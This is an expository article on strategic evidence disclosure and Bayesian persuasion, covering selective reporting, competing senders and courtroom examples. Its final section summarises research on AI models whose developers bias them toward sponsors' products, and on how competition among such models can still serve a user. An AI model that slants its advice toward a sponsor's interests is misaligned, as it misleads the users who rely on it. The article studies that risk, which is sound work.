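The theorem does not establish how fast she learns. At worst, the company shows 19% successes for the bad drug and 81% for the good one, which gives her 0.90 nats a month. A randomly chosen trial would give her 1.76 nats.

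### What the agent can achieve when the ranges overlap

When the states share more than one distribution of reports, the agent can do much more than block learning. Bird and Frug prove that it can produce any long-run distribution of posteriors that has finitely many values and averages to the prior. Every policy must meet the averaging condition because beliefs are a martingale.

For example, suppose the regulator initially gives the 60% drug a probability of 1/3 of being the one in front of her, with the 40% drug as the alternative. She approves a drug if her probability that it is good is at least 1/2. If she learned the truth, she would approve a third of the time. The company can instead adopt the following plan before it learns which drug it has:

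- If the drug is good, show successes 50% of the time for ever.
- If the drug is bad, toss a coin once. On heads, show successes 50% of the time for ever, and on tails, 40% of the time.

Both rates lie in the overlap. A long-run rate of 40% proves to the regulator that the drug is bad. A rate of 50% is equally likely to come from a good drug or a bad one, so her posterior is 1/2 and she approves. She approves two-thirds of the time, the most any source of information could achieve with a regulator who uses Bayes' rule.

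The plan depends on commitment, because a company that found its drug was bad would rather skip the coin toss. So Bird and Frug also study an agent who knows the state and chooses freely each period, such as a firm that wants to keep its credit rating. In one equilibrium, the agent shows good results whenever it can until the learner is willing to accept it, and then switches to reports that are equally likely in both states. The learner ignores these later reports, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. The switch also protects a good agent from losing acceptance through bad luck.

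Under this policy, three successes in a row raise the regulator's probability from 33% to 53%, when 50% would be enough. A good agent can correct this by sometimes showing a failure when it could show a success, which makes its successes less convincing. The equilibrium delays acceptance after a success so that the agent is willing to do this. With enough such adjustments, the approval rate gets arbitrarily close to two-thirds. Bird and Frug prove that this fails only if the prior is below the threshold but within one good report of it, here between 43% and 50%.

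The agent doesn't have to know the state at the outset. Bird and Frug describe a bureaucrat and a politician who both start out not knowing which reform is right. The bureaucrat wants to prevent reform, and the politician will act only if she is sure enough which reform is right. Each period the bureaucrat sees two signals, each right 60% of the time, and shows the politician one.

In each of the first seven periods, he shows her one of his two signals at random, which leaves seven that she has not seen. After that, whenever his two new signals conflict, he shows the one that contradicts the majority of those seven hidden signals. Both new signals favor the first answer 20 percentage points more often when that answer is true than when it is false. The hidden majority is right 71% of the time, which is just often enough for his choices between conflicting signals to offset this difference.

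The politician has then seen seven informative signals, and even if all seven agree, her posterior is only 94.5%. If she requires 95%, she never acts, even though she keeps receiving genuine evidence forever. This strategy works only if the overlap contains more than a single point, because the bureaucrat never becomes completely certain of the state.

With more than two states, an agent may be able to hide some distinctions but not others. If three drugs succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of trials, the company can show success rates of 4–36%, 25–75% and 64–96% respectively. It can make the middle drug look like either of the others, but the regulator will always learn to tell the worst drug from the best.

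### Other ways to select or alter evidence

The two-trial example is the model that Bird and Frug call selective forced disclosure. If the company could show both trials, a company with two successes would want to do so, and the regulator would suspect anyone who showed only one. Paul Milgrom and others showed around 1980 that such suspicion can lead companies to disclose all their evidence. The limit of one report a month prevents this. If the regulator could name the trial she wants to see before anyone knows its result, the company would have no choice to make, and she would see successes 40% or 60% of the time.

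The same theorem covers agents who can sometimes fabricate results. Suppose each trial gives the right answer with probability φ and the company can rewrite its result with probability p. The regulator is sure to learn if φ(1 − p) is above 1/2. If trials are right 90% of the time, she learns as long as the company can rewrite fewer than 44% of them. With 60% accuracy, the limit is 17%.

In another of Bird and Frug's examples, an analyst cleans data by discarding one of three measurements, each equal to −2, 0 or 2, and reporting the average of the other two. In one case the analyst can give the reports the same mean and variance in both states, but the learner still finds the truth because the frequencies of the individual reports differ. If the states are closer together, the analyst can make all the frequencies the same in both states, which prevents the learner from finding the truth.

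The trial example also assumes that the regulator knows how many trials the company runs. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies senders with large datasets whose size the receiver does not know. A sender with more data in a bad state can look like a sender with less data in a good one. For example, a company that runs two trials a month of a drug that succeeds 40% of the time can show 60% successes, just like an honest company that runs one trial a month of a drug that succeeds 60% of the time. A regulator who did not know the number of trials could not tell the companies apart, even though she could identify either drug if both companies ran one trial a month and reported every result.

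### When rival senders reveal more

A regulator might hope that a competitor will publish what the company hides. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find conditions under which this works. Their senders begin with no private information and simultaneously choose experiments, at no cost. Each can choose any experiment, including one whose errors are correlated in any way with the errors of the others. The receiver sees which experiments they chose. The senders may withhold the results, but the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the receiver saw the results directly.

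Each sender can add information but cannot remove what the others reveal. Given the others' experiments, a sender can produce any combined experiment that is at least as informative as theirs in Blackwell's sense, and no others. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no sender would gain on average by revealing more at any posterior it produces. This lets Gentzkow and Kamenica check each sender separately, without working out how the senders respond to one another.

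The main example is a trial in which the defendant is guilty with probability 30% and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. If a prosecutor who wants a conviction could choose the investigation, they would pick one that leaves the judge's probability of guilt at either 0 or 50%, which leads to conviction 60% of the time. If a defence lawyer could choose, they would investigate nothing, and the judge would always acquit.

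If both can investigate, the judge learns the truth and convicts 30% of the time. When the judge's posterior probability of guilt is above 0 but below 50%, the judge would acquit, so the prosecutor gains by revealing more. When it is at least 50% but below 100%, the judge would convict, so the defence gains by revealing more. Neither side has a reason to add evidence once the judge is certain. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that full revelation is the only equilibrium whenever the payoffs of some group of senders always sum to zero and at least one of them has a payoff that is not a straight-line function of beliefs between any two states.

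Whether the senders' interests conflict matters more than how many senders there are. With two or more, full revelation is always an equilibrium, because one sender can't hide what another reveals. But if they share an interest in secrecy, revealing nothing can also be an equilibrium, and they would all prefer it. In a variant of the courtroom example, both lawyers want to keep terrorists from learning how the government obtained a confession. If this concern has a weight of 16 relative to winning the case, the judge's probability in equilibrium can be as far from certainty as 25% or 75%.

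### When competition reduces disclosure

Competition can reduce the information revealed when senders can only provide evidence about themselves. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies. Each drug is highly effective for a given patient with probability 20%, independently of the other. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better drug only if it is more likely than not to be effective. Each company can either reveal whether its drug works for each patient or reveal nothing.

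| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The table lists the share of patients who buy from company 1, followed by the share who buy from company 2. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, because revealing that its drug fails sends the less demanding patients to the rival. So both reveal nothing, and each sells to 25% of patients. If they colluded, both would reveal, each would sell to 34%, and patients would be better informed. If each company could also test its rival's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

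The general condition is that, whatever the others reveal, each sender can produce alone any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this "Blackwell-connected". They prove that this condition holds if and only if collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the senders' preferences. Limiting how much evidence each sender can supply can violate the condition. For example, if two food companies can each supply only a limited amount of evidence about genetically modified crops, and only one company benefits from the evidence, the public gets half of what the two would provide together.

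Even with this condition, competition need not make the receiver better off, because the Blackwell order may not rank the competitive and collusive outcomes. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, both senders want to reveal an important fact, but not together with a minor one. If each is already revealing the minor fact, neither wants to add the important one, and the receiver is worse off than if the senders had colluded. The condition also doesn't guarantee that competition helps her if evidence is costly, if senders move in turn and stay silent for fear of provoking a reply, or if one sender can hide another's evidence among irrelevant material.

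Adding a rival with the same limited powers as the company does not solve the problem in the two-trial example either. Suppose a competitor that knows the drug's quality also runs two trials a month and shows one. If each firm shows a success half the time, whatever the drug's quality, the regulator has reason to ignore both, and neither can change her mind by reporting differently. There is therefore still an equilibrium in which she learns nothing. The courtroom result avoids this because the judge sees which investigation each lawyer chose, so a lawyer can change the judge's beliefs by choosing a more revealing one.

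### Advice from several misaligned AI models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a user who consults AI models whose developers want to influence her decisions. In its example, a doctor uses models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model favours effective treatments but also its sponsor's drugs. If every treatment has one sponsor and the biases are equally strong, averaging the models' preferences cancels the biases and ranks the treatments as the doctor would.

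The general condition, called market alignment, requires the user's payoff to be close to a weighted average of the models' payoffs. For payoffs between 0 and 1, there must be weights w_i that are non-negative and sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y, where U_i is model i's payoff and u is the user's. No single model has to be close to her. The weights cannot be negative, because otherwise a single model that wanted the exact opposite of what she wants would qualify.

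Suppose the developers first fix how their models will behave, and the user then chooses the model that helps her most. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium her expected payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her. If it were lower, any developer could get her to choose its model by making it behave like the perfectly aligned one, and her payoff would rise by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the developers' payoffs tracks hers to within ε, so it would rise too, and at least one developer would gain by making the switch. This is impossible in equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing its model's behaviour.

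A similar guarantee holds if she consults all the models together, provided that an aligned model could tell her the best action. The guarantee also requires the developers to respond to one another. In a courtroom example where this fails, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each choose evidence as if the other did not exist. The judge hears both and gets an average payoff of 5/3, which is no more than she would get with no evidence. With full information, she would get 2.

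Most of the experiments test the condition rather than the behaviour of real developers. Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt describing an ordinary person's moral judgement, had a language model use it to score 1,000 ethical scenarios, and treated the scores as the user's preferences. They produced 100 rephrasings of the prompt to represent imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted average of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single model's. In a second test, the target was people's average ratings of films, and the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to sum to 1. Equal weights worked poorly, and on the films they did worse than the best single model.

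Rephrasings of the user's own prompt are a favourable case, since their errors may well scatter around her preferences, but the results were similar when the prompts described different characters, such as a utilitarian or a legal analyst. Collina and colleagues also compared nine language models with real people's answers to opinion surveys. Again, the best non-negative combination of models consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model.

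They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six models. The user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level, and in most cases adding a second model raised the payoff significantly.

The guarantee depends on how closely the weighted average matches the user's payoff. Collina and colleagues show that enough models will satisfy the condition if each model's payoff equals the user's plus independent error with mean zero. With ten actions and ten states, their bound requires 415 models to achieve an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability, and the user could still lose up to 0.2. Fewer may be enough in practice. But if all the models share a bias, adding more like them doesn't remove it. The theorem also assumes that the user understands how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from its advice. Finally, it assumes that developers reach an equilibrium, which can be hard even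 to compute.

The problem is harder when users have different goals. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that a similar guarantee holds for every user if developers can tailor their models to each user and a version of market alignment holds for each of them. If each developer must offer everyone the same model, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which the models reveal almost nothing. A developer may withhold information that would help all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. A stronger condition, that developers' payoffs be close to non-negative combinations of the users' payoffs, restores the guarantee under some further assumptions. In tests on the opinion surveys, the approximation errors for this stronger condition were about 40% larger.
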